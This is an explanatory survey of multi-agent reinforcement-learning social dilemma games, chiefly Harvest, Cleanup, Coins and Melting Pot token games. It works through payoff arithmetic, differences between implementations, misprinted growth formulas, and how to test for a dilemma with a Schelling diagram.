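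### Measuring restraint

Researchers have tried different ways to measure what agents do to the stock of apples in Harvest, and each can go wrong. Counting shots, as researchers did in Gathering, would be misleading in Harvest.

Guo and colleagues score agents by the number of apples left on the map. This score usually separates selfish agents from restrained ones, but a higher score doesn't mean a better harvest, because an agent that never eats also scores very well. They found that agents trained to be strongly altruistic sometimes held back so much that the group's return fell. On the Open map, such agents left about 38 apples, compared with about 24 for agents trained on a common reward.

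*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) counts the episodes in which an agent eats the last apple. This records the irreversible step directly, but attributes the depletion only to the agent that took the last apple. If one agent eats four apples in the five-tree patch and another eats the fifth, only the second would look like a defector.

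Hughes and colleagues avoided the problem of classification by changing the game for some agents. They created cooperators by preventing these agents from gathering apples where few remained. These agents can't strip a patch, whatever they learn, but the designer has to choose the apple density below which the restriction applies. In the five-tree patch, the best threshold would keep three apples on the trees, and a rule that protected only the last apple would leave growth at less than half its maximum.

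### How newer rules alter the conflict

Small changes to regrowth can change when the conflict occurs in an episode. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used two versions of the game, in both of which every agent could see the whole map. The smaller version had two agents and one tree with 16 apples on an 8 × 8 grid. The larger had four agents and three trees on a 16 × 16 grid. In the larger version, a tree disappeared permanently once agents had eaten all its apples, and apples grew back only up to a total of 16 across the map.

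The cap makes early restraint less valuable. While more than 16 apples remain, no new ones can grow, so agents lose no regrowth by eating the surplus. The conflict begins once the stock falls to the cap, or earlier if an agent is about to eat a tree's last apple. A designer who adds a cap should therefore measure the agents' incentives both at the start and after the initial surplus is gone.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested three groups of agents in the larger version, removing some of the apples during each episode. Agents moving at random ate the last apple in all 50 episodes, and agents trained with PPO to eat as many apples as they could did so in 25. The third group's reward also included a term learned from episodes in which groups had coped well with disruption. These agents ate the last apple in 6 episodes and ate more apples than either of the other groups.

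Agents trained on selfish rewards thus caused collapse less often than agents moving at random. The opposite happened on Perolat and colleagues' large map, where random agents left plenty of apples and competent ones destroyed the stock. An empty orchard is therefore weak evidence of a dilemma, because on a small map even random agents can exhaust it.

In a version of Harvest described in *Gossip Agents*, an apple can't grow on a square where an agent is standing. In the five-tree patch with three apples left, an agent that waits on one of the two empty squares halves the rate of growth. It can avoid this harm by guarding the patch from beside it. Agents that crowd into a patch can also slow its regrowth even if they eat nothing.

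The most extensive changes come from *OpenSocialJax*, in which Guo and colleagues put five language-model agents on maps with six patches. Each apple goes through three visible stages, unripe, ripe and overripe, and gives a different reward at each. The agents have to discover which stage gives the highest reward, and this depends on the apple's colour. The stage at which an agent eats an apple also affects how quickly that square recovers, and the most rewarding stage may slow regrowth the most.

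Ripening creates a conflict that would exist even if apples never grew back. Suppose an unripe apple is worth 0.25 points and a ripe one 1 point. Ignoring discounting, an agent should wait only if the apple has more than a one-in-four chance of surviving until it ripens. If the unripe apple is worth 0.5 points, that chance must exceed one half. Each additional rival makes the apple less likely to survive, so agents may eat apples early even though they would all score higher if they all waited.

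An overripe apple eventually rots, and its square then grows a new one after a fixed delay, even if there are no other apples nearby. A square whose apple was eaten still needs nearby apples to regrow. Sparing one apple keeps a patch alive, as in the original game, but the other empty squares can't regrow while that apple is missing, so sparing one is less reliable than sparing several.

In these experiments, knowing the rules was not enough to produce a good harvest. By the fifth round, agents in most teams knew between 69 and 78 per cent of the payoffs. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 agents took 72 per cent of their apples at the best-paying stage, compared with 35 to 52 per cent for agents in the other teams. The Claude teams earned an average of 13.5 points per agent and the others between 8.3 and 10.2, but all the teams eventually ran out of apples.

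After it and another agent had stripped a patch, one Claude agent wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch," which is consistent with the growth table for the five-tree patch. This rule was useful in a team that followed it. The group of five different models stripped the orchard as fast as the other models' own teams had. In that group, the Claude agent still chose the highest-reward apples but stopped leaving any to regrow, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others."

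Agents could use a beam here too, which sent its target back to a starting point and then froze it for 12 steps. In one of the mixed games, the Claude agent identified the rival responsible for most of the depletion and reported that hitting it once or twice hadn't stopped it. Perolat and colleagues' agents needed hundreds of episodes of collapse before frequent tagging restored their apples, while the language models had five rounds.

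## Cleaning a shared river: the Cleanup game

In Cleanup, the river game of Hughes and colleagues, somebody has to clean the river for new apples to grow. Leaving apples uneaten doesn't help them grow, unlike in Harvest, where agents can keep an orchard alive by leaving enough apples on the trees.

### One cycle of the rules

An episode of Cleanup starts with no apples in the orchard and the river saturated, which means that waste covers 40 per cent of it. Agents clear waste by firing a cleaning beam at it. Once the river drops below saturation, apples begin to grow, and they grow faster as the river gets cleaner. On each step, a new tile of waste appears with probability 0.5, unless the river is already saturated. If all the agents stop cleaning, a completely clean river of 100 tiles takes about 80 steps to become saturated again, at which point apples stop growing.

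The saturated start ensures that a group in which nobody cleans earns nothing. If the river started clean, five defectors could collect apples for 80 steps while growth fell from its maximum to zero. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) starts the river slightly above the critical level, so cleaning the first few tiles produces no apples. This makes the game harder to learn, because agents that explore at random see no apples until they happen to clean enough. A group may therefore earn nothing because its agents never discovered what cleaning does, rather than because of the incentive to free-ride.

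Waste keeps arriving, so the agents have to keep cleaning. If they keep the river below saturation, about 500 new tiles of waste appear over 1,000 steps. An agent that has done its share can stop at any moment and benefit from the others' work. Neglect does no lasting damage, whereas a stripped patch in Harvest may never recover. Waste in the river never goes far beyond 40 per cent, so a group that has ignored it for 900 steps can restore the river as quickly as one that has ignored it for 100.

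### Why a free action is costly

In the original game, firing the cleaning beam carries no point penalty, but it takes time that an agent could spend eating. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) attributes the dilemma to the distance between the river and the orchard.

Suppose an agent in the orchard eats one apple every four steps, and the river is 15 steps away. A round trip with ten steps of cleaning takes 40 steps, so the agent misses ten apples, 7.5 of them because of the walking. If the river were beside the trees, the agent would miss 2.5 apples for the same cleaning.

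As in the 50-square corridor, distance also gives other agents the first chance at the apples that cleaning produces. Suppose the agent leaves the river ten tiles below saturation and nobody else cleans. New waste covers a tile every two steps on average, so the river is only 2.5 tiles below saturation when the agent gets back to the orchard. Apple growth is proportional to the number of tiles below saturation, so about 15 of every 16 extra apples will have grown during the walk. If the walk took only five steps, more than half of them would not have grown yet when the agent arrived.

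Cleaning also takes skill, according to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). An agent has to move around the river and aim well, so two agents that spend equal time there may contribute very different amounts.

### A misprint in the growth rule

The supplement of Hughes and colleagues gives the probability of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river. As printed, this formula makes a dirtier river produce more apples. But in the paper's main text, apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up, and in the supplement itself, agents earn nothing until somebody cleans. Implementing the printed formula would remove the incentive to clean.

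Hughes, Zhu and colleagues print a formula that slopes the right way, which had already appeared in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). If F is the share of the river covered by waste, the probability of a new apple at an empty site is

p × (D − F)/(D − A),

where p is the highest growth probability, D is the share of waste at which growth stops, and A is the share at or below which growth is at its highest. The result can't go below 0 or above p.

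Later versions of the game commonly use p = 0.05, D = 0.4 and A = 0, which reduces this formula to 0.125 × (0.4 − F). The supplement's constant of 0.125 therefore probably came from this formula and was right, with x meant to be how far the river is below saturation.

Guo and colleagues give an equivalent formula for *SocialJax* but call D the lower bound of the pollution range and A the upper bound. With the bounds in that order, growth would again rise with pollution. The formula works if D is larger than A, as it is in the versions that print values for both.

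### Constants in different versions

Most researchers have used a later implementation of the game. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues released an open-source version in 2019, and *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) reports its default settings. The documentation page *Clean Up* describes a port of the Melting Pot version and lists the constants the port takes from the original. The table gives growth as a probability per step.

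| Version | Agents | Highest growth | Growth stops at | New waste per step | River at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | 0.05 (inferred) | 40% waste | 0.5 | saturated |
| Open-source code, in Radke and colleagues | 6 | 0.05 | 40% waste | at random | – |
| Melting Pot, in *Clean Up* | 7 | 0.05 | 40% waste | 0.5 after step 50 | waste set by the map |
| *SocialJax* | 7 | symbol only | symbol only | 0.5 after step 50 | described as clean |
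| Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, agents | 5 | 0.03 | 32% waste | 0.5 | saturated in training, clean in tests |
| Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, people | 5 | 0.067 | 60% waste | 0.6 | clean |

In the version for people, growth stays at its maximum until waste covers 30 per cent of the river. If a river of 100 tiles starts clean, the whole group can go about 50 steps without cleaning before growth starts to fall. In the version for agents, the first tile of waste slows growth. The version for people therefore gives players more room to take turns, and makes cleaning pointless once waste is below 30 per cent.

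The river's starting state determines how much a group of defectors can earn. Guo and colleagues write that the river in *SocialJax* stays uncontaminated for the first 50 steps, which should let even the most selfish group eat some apples. Yet their selfish agents earned an average of zero. The river may start dirty, with only new waste delayed for 50 steps, as in the Melting Pot port.

In most versions of Cleanup, at most one new tile of waste appears per step in the whole river. Radke and colleagues instead describe waste as appearing with some probability at each clean tile. If that probability were 0.5, a clean river of 100 tiles would gain about 50 tiles of waste in a single step, and no group could keep it clean.

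The order in which a program carries out the agents' actions can affect the result. In the open-source version, a cleaning shot consists of three parallel beams up to five tiles long, and each beam stops at the first waste it hits. The code fires the agents' beams in a fixed order. When two agents clean on the same step, the first may clear a nearby tile and let the second reach one behind it. With the order reversed, the same two shots may clean only one tile. Processing agents in a random order would avoid consistently favouring one of them.

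### How many cleaners the river needs

The steady arrival of waste sets a minimum number of cleaners, although the growth rule does not. Waste arrives at 0.5 tiles per step, and cleaners make lasting progress only if they remove it faster than that. If a cleaner averages 0.6 tiles per step over an episode, including time spent walking and eating, one is enough. If each cleaner averages 0.2, the group needs three. Two would remove only 0.4 tiles per step, so the river would stay close to saturation and apples would grow at only a few per cent of the maximum rate.

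The number of cleaners needed determines which kind of dilemma the game is. Suppose five agents play for 1,000 steps. A cooperator spends half its time cleaning and half in the orchard, and a defector spends all its time in the orchard. If enough agents cooperate, the orchard yields 2,520 apples, which the agents share in proportion to the time they spend there. Otherwise, it yields none. Each cell below gives an agent's return from cooperating, followed by its return from defecting.

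| Other cooperators | One needed | Three needed | Five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 315 / 560 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 360 / 630 | 360 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 420 / 720 | 420 / 720 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 504 / 840 | 504 / 840 | 504 / 0 |

If one cleaner is enough, an agent among four defectors earns 280 by cooperating and nothing by defecting, so there is no fear. Once another agent cleans, defecting earns more than cooperating, so there is greed. The stable outcome is one cleaner and four free-riders, much like Chicken. The group then gets all 2,520 apples, so the remaining conflict is over who cleans.

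If the group needs three cleaners, an agent benefits from cleaning only when exactly two others already do. The group can settle with three cleaners, but it can also get stuck with one or none, because no agent can then improve its return by changing only its own behaviour. If all five agents have to clean, greed also disappears, since an agent that stops cleaning loses its own apples along with everyone else's.

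Guo and colleagues found that apples in *SocialJax* grew only when at least three agents cooperated, and that their agents' payoffs showed greed but not fear. This matches the middle column, where the first two cleaners earn the same as defectors. Such a tie does not count as fear under the formal conditions, but it can still prevent cooperation because a learning agent gets no reward for being the first or second to clean. In the experiment with people, a lone cooperator did better than players in groups where nobody cooperated, as in the left column.

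The number of cleaners needed depends on the rules, the size of the map, the range of the beam and the agents' aim. Further training can improve their aim enough that a game that once needed three cleaners needs only one.

A version of the game in the MOOG library, documented under *Module moog_demos.example_configs.cleanup*, requires no minimum amount of cleaning. When an agent touches a poisoned fountain, the fountain becomes clean and one spoiled fruit turns ripe, however many other agents clean. When an agent eats a ripe fruit, the fruit spoils and one fountain becomes poisoned. Pollution comes from eating rather than from the passage of time, so it stops if the group stops eating.

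*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) adds a coordination problem with two colours of waste. If s₁ and s₂ are the two colours' shares of the remaining waste, the printed growth probability is

0.05 × (1 − 0.25 × (s₁ × s₂)¹⁰).

The product of the shares can't exceed 0.25, and 0.25 to the tenth power is less than one in a million, so under the formula as printed, cleaning would have almost no effect on growth. The formula makes more sense if the product is meant to be divided by 0.25 inside the brackets. Growth would then be zero when the colours are evenly mixed, and about 99 per cent of its maximum when the mix is 80 to 20. This reading fits the variant's name, Cleanup with a startup problem, because agents would have to concentrate on the same colour before any apples grew. A cleaned tile stays clean for at least 100 seconds, which gives the cleaner time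 to walk back and eat some of the apples it helped to grow.

### Dividing the work

Extra cleaners can reduce the harvest because they leave fewer agents to pick apples. Suppose each of five agents either cleans or picks for a whole episode, and each picker can eat at most 500 apples. Each additional cleaner makes more apples grow, but the increase is smaller each time.

| Full-time cleaners | Apples that can grow | Apples the pickers can eat | Apples eaten |
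|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 1 | 900 | 2,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The group does best with two cleaners, the same number as in Hughes and colleagues' most successful groups. Radke and colleagues also found that six agents do best with four pickers and two cleaners, and this division remained best when they changed the waste threshold and the growth rate.

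"Everyone cooperates" is therefore ambiguous, as it was in the corridor. If all five agents clean full-time, they earn nothing, but if they take turns so that each cleans for two-fifths of the episode, two are at the river at any time and each agent can earn about 300, minus the reward it loses while walking.

Taking turns at cleaning is fairer than fixed roles, which leave the cleaners with nothing, but it requires more walking. If the river is 20 steps from the orchard, an agent that cleans in one shift of 400 steps spends 40 steps walking there and back. An agent that splits the same work into ten shifts of 40 steps spends 400 steps walking. A designer who wants turn-taking to be practical should therefore keep the river fairly close to the orchard, although this also makes cleaning less of a sacrifice.

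Hughes, Zhu and colleagues trained agents that lost some reward when they cleaned less than the group average and a smaller amount when they cleaned more. When the agents could see how much each of the others had cleaned recently, they took turns at the river, as groups of people did in the same study. These groups of agents earned 604 points on average, compared with 339 when noise obscured who had cleaned. Agents divided the river into territories less when they could identify each other. The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn because a cleaner's return to the orchard reliably predicts that the river will soon fill with pollution. Agents that start by wandering at random are unlikely to stay in separate parts of the river long enough to learn that territories work.

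A designer can also produce specialists by changing the agents' rewards. *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020) trained one policy with an extra point for each unit of waste it cleaned and another with a one-point penalty instead. The resulting groups collected nearly as many apples as possible. Their division of labour came from the added rewards, so it doesn't show that selfish agents would settle into the same roles.

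Radke and colleagues instead divided six agents into teams whose members shared their apples equally. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than six separate individuals, and also more than a single team of six, even though that team had no conflict of interest. In a small team, a cleaner gets a substantial share of its teammates' apples, and its actions still have a visible effect on its reward. In the team of six, each agent receives only a sixth of any apple it picks, so it has more difficulty learning which of its actions helped.

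### Charging for cleaning

Gallego deducts 1 point from an agent each time it fires the cleaning beam. Suppose each cooperator in the five-agent example fires 100 times. If one cleaner is enough, a lone cooperator earns 180 points instead of 0. If the group needs three, a lone cooperator loses 100 points while a defector scores 0. The deduction turns the tie in the middle column into fear, and it produces a Stag Hunt when five cleaners are needed.

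A fee also affects learning differently from a long walk. With only a long walk, an agent exploring at random in a saturated game can try the cleaning beam without losing anything, because there are no apples to miss. With a fee, it loses a point per shot and may learn to avoid the beam before it has seen any apples grow. Selfish agents that never clean in this version may have failed to learn what the beam does.

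The fee also means that too much cleaning lowers the group's total reward. Gallego ran the same experiment in Cleanup as in Gathering, in which language models wrote and revised one program for all ten agents. The first programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −1.01 points per step for the whole group, so the agents lost more by firing beams and being fined than they gained from apples. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs reached 1.79 when the feedback contained only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also contained measures such as equality and sustainability.

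Gallego explains the difference by noting that too few and too many cleaners can produce the same low reward. The other measures help distinguish these mistakes. With too few cleaners, the apples run out early, and with too many, the cleaners lose out while the pickers get the apples. In a program written with reward alone as feedback, only four of the ten agents ever cleaned, each starting at its own fixed level of waste. A program written with the fuller feedback sent more agents to the river as waste increased and moved them to where a shot would remove the most waste, so better aim accounts for some of the improvement.

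### The fining beam

Agents in the original game also have the fining beam from Harvest. If the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 point and its target loses 50; a miss has no penalty. In the example where three cleaners are needed, an agent whose four companions all cooperate gains 336 points by free-riding. Seven fines would more than cancel that gain, and the agents that imposed them would lose only 7 points in total. Fines can therefore deter free-riding at little loss to the agents that impose them, if they hit the right agent.

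An agent in the orchard may not be able to tell who is free-riding, because a free-rider eating apples looks the same as a cleaner taking a break to eat. Even a correctly aimed fine doesn't indicate what the target should do instead. In Harvest, an agent can avoid fines by staying away from sparse patches, which also protects the apples. In Cleanup, it can avoid them by staying out of the beam's range, but this doesn't clean the river.

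The results of Hughes and colleagues fit this account. The dislike of earning less than others, which led agents to police Harvest with fines, didn't improve cooperation in Cleanup. Cooperation improved when agents disliked earning *more* than others, but only if most of the group shared this dislike, since selfish agents could exploit those that had it.

Some later versions use a different penalty. In the Melting Pot port, a hit removes its target for 50 steps, so even selfish agents have a reason to attack, as in Gathering. But removing a cleaner also lets waste build up, and *Clean Up* warns that frequent attacks can leave too few agents to do the work. Gallego's penalty beam fines its target 50 points and removes it for 25 steps, so an agent may fire it to enforce cleaning or to get more apples.

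## Payoffs written into the rules: coins, mining, gifts and token games

In Harvest and Cleanup, agents affect one another through the supply of apples, so a designer has to account for growth, waste and walking times to work out how much one agent's choice reduces the others' rewards. A more direct method is to tie the harm or benefit to a single event. For example, when one agent picks up an object, the rules can change another agent's reward on the same step.

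### A dilemma that algebra can prove

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use a game simple enough to check by hand. Two players start at opposite ends of a row of squares. On each step, each player moves one square forward, towards the other's starting point, or one square back. A player that moves back from its own starting square stays where it is. If A is a squares from its start and B is b squares from its own, their rewards on that step are

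A: a − 2b  B: b − 2a

Each square that A advances therefore brings it 1 point on every step it stays there, and costs B 2 points.

In a row of three squares, with three moves and rewards counted after each move, a player that always advances is 1, 2 and 2 squares from its start, which adds up to 5. A player that always moves back stays at 0. Without discounting, R is 0, T is 5, P is 5 − 10 = −5 and S is −10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 5.

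The result doesn't depend on the length of the row, the number of steps or the discount factor. If D is the discounted sum of an advancing player's distances from its start, then T = D, R = 0, P = −D and S = −2D. The two players' rewards on each step sum to −(a + b), so every advance lowers the total. Advancing earns a player more against any fixed sequence of moves by the other player, because its return is a term that depends on its own moves minus a term that depends only on the other player's moves.

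Zhu and colleagues found that selfish agents trained with PPO didn't learn to cooperate in games of 16 steps. They also trained agents that could each propose a next move and commit to it if both agreed. Those agents reached a return of zero, the best the pair can do.

### Coins

In Coins, a player gains 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when its partner takes a coin of the player's colour. Players therefore have to reach a coin before they can do any harm. The intended game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but its exact payoffs depend on who reaches the coins first.

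Let c coins of each colour appear during an episode, and assume that the players pick up all of them. Two cooperators collect c each. Two players that ignore colour each collect c coins, half of them the partner's, so each gains c, loses c and ends with nothing. If a defector reaches a share q of a cooperator's coins, the payoffs are

R = c, P = 0, T = c(1 + q), S = c(1 − 3q).

The game has greed whenever the defector reaches any of the cooperator's coins, but it has fear only if the defector reaches more than a third of them. With c = 68 and q = 0.61, the formulas give T of about 109 and S of about −56, which closely match the payoffs Lerer and Peysakhovich measured. The defector won more than half of the races, perhaps because the cooperator had trained with a partner that left its coins alone and so had never needed to hurry.

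The formulas no longer hold when coins are so plentiful that players can't collect them all. Suppose a cooperator collects 100 coins in an episode, while a defector, which takes the nearest coin of either colour, collects 110, half of them its partner's. Then R = 100, T = 110, P = 0 and S = −10. Mutual defection still leaves each player 100 points worse off than mutual cooperation, but a player gains only 10 points by defecting.

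Versions of the game differ in how often new coins appear. Lerer and Peysakhovich add a new coin with probability 0.1 per step, and only when the board is empty. *JaxMARL* (2023) replaces each coin at once with another of the same colour, so the number of coins depends on how fast the players move. If both players reach a coin together, each gets a copy, so the race for coins matters less. *D3C* (2020) gives the probability of a new coin as 0.005 per step, in episodes of 500 steps. If this applies to the whole board, an average of 2.5 coins of each colour appear per episode, but if it applies to each of the 25 squares, about 60 do. Peysakhovich and Lerer use an 8 × 8 board instead of the original 5 × 5 and warn that the payoffs of the two versions are not directly comparable. Some versions, such as those in *Fairness over Equality*, also give the two players unequal chances.

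*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) reverses the idea with a game called Collect, in which agents cooperate by picking up each other's coins instead of leaving them alone. Each coin gives 2 points to the agent of the same colour, whoever picks it up, and an agent loses 1 point for picking up another's coin. If two agents can each pick up k of the other's coins, then R = k, P = 0, T = 2k and S = −k, which is again a Prisoner's Dilemma.

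Collect has four agents, each in its own room, so the placement of the coins determines who can help whom. If A's room contains B's coins, B's contains C's, C's contains D's and D's contains A's, no agent can repay the one that helps it. Tit-for-tat between two agents is then impossible, although the rewards are unchanged.

### Coop Mining

Many games of this kind come from *Melting Pot 2.0*, which contains more than 50 environments and over 250 test scenarios. In these scenarios, trained agents meet unfamiliar partners, some of which were trained with altered rewards to make them always cooperate or always defect.

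In the Coop Mining game, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point. Two agents who mine the same lump of gold within three steps get 8 points each, but if nobody joins in, or too many do, the gold earns nothing. The designers compare the game to a Stag Hunt, with iron as the hare, so the intended motive for defecting is fear.

Making gold scarcer than iron can add greed. In the *SocialJax* version, by Guo and colleagues, iron appears 2.5 times as often as gold. If agents are fast enough to mine everything they look for, and two agents share each lump of gold, then n agents who all mine only gold each earn an average of 16/n points per lump. An agent that switches to iron has it all to itself and earns 2.5 points in the same time. Switching therefore lowers an agent's earnings in a group of six, where gold earns each agent 2.67 points, but raises them in a group of seven, where gold earns each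 agent 2.29. Guo and colleagues allow up to four agents to share a lump. If four always did, greed would appear only with 13 or more agents.

This may be why Guo and colleagues' measured payoffs in Coop Mining show mainly greed, although they list the game as a Stag Hunt. Their own explanation is that cooperators tend to leave the iron to the defector. Mining the iron also benefits the group, because the group's total per lump of gold then rises from 16 points to 18.5. As in Cleanup, the best group therefore includes someone who doesn't do the "cooperative" job.

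When ore is plentiful, the agents' time matters more than the supply. If trying for gold takes as long as mining two lumps of iron, it is worthwhile only if the probability that a partner arrives in time is above one quarter. Agents that already move around together risk little by trying for gold, while agents scattered over a large map may be right to ignore it.

### Gift Refinements

Agents in Gift Refinements collect tokens and can eat them at any time for 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam that gives a token to another agent. The giver loses one token, and the receiver gets three of a more refined type. If the receiver passes on a refined token, it triples once more, so one raw token can become nine. Further gifts only move these tokens between agents.

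If two agents each have one raw token and decide simultaneously whether to give it away, the payoffs are R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, the same as in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. Guo and colleagues nevertheless list the game as a Stag Hunt, a label that fits better if agents return gifts and stop giving to agents that don't.

Because the agents take turns, cooperation requires trust at each stage. Suppose A gives B one token, which becomes three. If B gives all three back, A has nine and can return four, leaving A with five and B with four. But A would earn more by eating all nine. If B expects that, it should eat its three, and if A expects B to do so, A should eat the original token. In *SocialJax*, selfish agents earned a return of 105, while agents trained on a common reward earned 505, almost five times as much. If both groups collected the same number of raw tokens,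 the largest possible ratio would be nine.

The time agents spend moving can remove the dilemma here as well. The first gift of a token adds two tokens to the pair's total. If two agents need ten steps to meet and line up the beam, and each could otherwise collect a token every five steps, they give up four tokens to gain two. Keeping the token is then best for the pair as well as for each agent. If tokens are rare enough that each agent finds one every 20 steps, the pair gives up only one token to make the same gift, so the gift raises their total. An agent can hold at most 15 tokens of each type, so a partner with a full inventory can't accept a gift.

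### Playing a payoff table with tokens

Melting Pot also has games whose rules include an explicit payoff table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, eight players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, both earn points from a table with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5. They then leave the map for 50 steps and start again with one token of each kind.

The mixture of tokens that a player holds works like a randomised choice. If v is the share of "cooperate" tokens in its own inventory and w is the share in the other player's, it earns

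1 + 4w − v − vw.

A higher v always lowers the player's own payoff and raises the other's, so each meeting is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The initial tokens weaken the dilemma, because a player that collects three "cooperate" tokens has four out of five, which makes v only 0.8. If everyone collects three tokens of one kind, the payoffs are R = 2.76, P = 1.56, S = 0.84 and T = 3.84, and greed (T − R) falls from 2 points to 1.08. If the rules let players fire before they have collected anything, two players who do so earn 2.25 each, more than two who first collect "defect" tokens.

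The time between meetings can change the dilemma more than this. The next table gives each player's total over 1,000 steps in a two-player game, assuming that players collect only one kind of token and meet as soon as both are ready. It ignores the initial tokens.

| Steps to collect "cooperate" tokens | Steps to collect "defect" tokens | Steps off the map | R | P | S | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
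| 10 | 10 | 5 | 200 | 67 | 0 | 333 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 17 | 0 | 50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 55 | 67 | 0 | 91 | no dilemma |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 200 | 18 | 0 | 91 | Stag Hunt |

Every row uses the same payoffs per meeting. In the third row, the "cooperate" tokens are so far away that two defectors make up for earning only 1 point per meeting by meeting more often. In the second row, the long break after each meeting makes the difference in walking time less important, so the dilemma remains. In the last row, exploiting a cooperator takes so long that it is no longer worthwhile. Melting Pot uses a break of 50 steps in its arenas and 5 in its two-player versions, so the same badly placed tokens could remove the dilemma from the two-player version but not from the arena.

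Scarcity can have this effect even on a well-balanced map. *Melting Pot 2.0* describes a scenario in which one trained agent joins seven players that strongly prefer "cooperate" tokens. These tokens often run out, so it is hard to earn much by cooperating. R therefore falls as more players cooperate, even though the payoff table stays the same. Searching for partners also matters because players can't see each other's inventories. Among eight players, a cooperator that watches what others collect can fire at other cooperators and avoid defectors, but it can't stop a defector from firing at it.

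A designer can change the type of game by replacing four payoffs, but the new payoffs still need checking. Guo and colleagues set S to −1 instead of 0 in their four-player arena, which doubles fear (P − S) from 1 point to 2. Melting Pot's version of Chicken has R = 3, P = 0, S = 2 and T = 5. T + S is 7 and 2R is 6, so two players earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. The game therefore fails one of Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, and *Melting Pot 2.0* recommends taking turns against a tit-for-tat partner.

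### Easier checking and simpler dynamics

Defection is easier to recognise when the rules set the payoffs directly. In Coins, a researcher can count how many coins of the partner's colour an agent takes, without having to decide how many shots make an agent aggressive or how many apples a restrained one should leave. This count helps explain a result in *D3C*, where agents adjust how much weight they give to each other's rewards. The agents learned to cooperate, lapsed for a while and then cooperated again. During the lapse they took more of each other's coins, so they had started to defect and had not just become worse at collecting.

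Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number preserves the type of dilemma, but it can change what agents learn. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned how much to reward each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents cooperated at the original scale, but cooperation broke down when the researchers rescaled the payoffs. A designer who compares algorithms across games should therefore keep the size of the rewards similar.

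These games have less of the difficulty that drew researchers to grid worlds. Players in Coins can't ruin the future supply by taking too many coins, and they don't have to discover a connection like the one in Cleanup between a clean river and distant apples. *Melting Pot 2.0* similarly calls its Mushrooms game a sequential social dilemma but not an intertemporal one, because the effects on others are immediate. Coop Mining and Gift Refinements keep more of the difficulty, since agents have to find partners in the first and a gift may be repaid only later in the second. Success in Coins is weak evidence that a method will work in Cleanup, where Hughes and colleagues' penalty for being ahead stopped helping when it was delayed.

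A designer can add delay to Coins by subtracting the 2-point penalty some time after the partner takes the coin. With a delay of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts for about 37 per cent as much. If each player gets half of the coins that both want, greed and fear stay at c/2 each, while the harm of mutual defection, R − P, falls from c to 0.37c. The designer can then lengthen the delay gradually to find the point at which agents stop cooperating, while keeping the temptation to defect constant.

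## Testing for a dilemma with a Schelling diagram

In Coins, a designer can estimate the payoffs from the number of coins and the share that a defector reaches. In Harvest and Cleanup, the payoffs also depend on walking, regrowth and skill, so the designer has to measure them by letting agents play. For two players, the results fit in a payoff table. For larger groups, researchers usually plot them in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1973 analysed either-or choices such as whether to wear a hockey helmet.

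For a group of N agents, the procedure is as follows:

1. Obtain a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies.
2. Form every mix, from no cooperators to N. Draw the policies at random and rotate the starting positions, so that neither type always has the better place.
3. Play many episodes of each mix with learning switched off. Record what each agent earns under the game's own rules, leaving out any bonus that it received only in training.
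4. Average the cooperators' returns and the defectors' returns separately for each mix.
5. Plot each average above the number of *other* agents that cooperate. In a group with three cooperators, a cooperator has two cooperating companions and a defector has three.
6. Compare the two curves at the same point on the horizontal axis.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues write C(x) for a cooperator's return when x of the other agents cooperate, and D(x) for a defector's return when x of the others cooperate. Five agents can form six mixes of cooperators and defectors, which give ten average returns, five for cooperators and five for defectors.

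### Reading a five-player diagram

Suppose the measurements come out like this:

| Other cooperators (x) | C(x) | D(x) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | defect |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | defect |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | cooperate |
| 3 | 17 | 20 | defect |
| 4 | 18 | 26 | defect |

Five cooperators earn 18 each, more than the 5 that each of five defectors earns and more than the 2 that a lone cooperator earns. Defecting earns 3 points more than cooperating at the left end of the diagram, which shows fear, and 8 points more at the right end, which shows greed. The game is therefore a social dilemma with both motives.

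A mix with k cooperators is an equilibrium if no agent would gain by switching. This requires C(k − 1) to be at least D(k − 1), so that no cooperator gains by defecting, and D(k) to be at least C(k), so that no defector gains by cooperating. Hughes and colleagues explain the same idea as a pressure on the number of cooperators, which pushes it down where defecting has the higher payoff and up where cooperating does.

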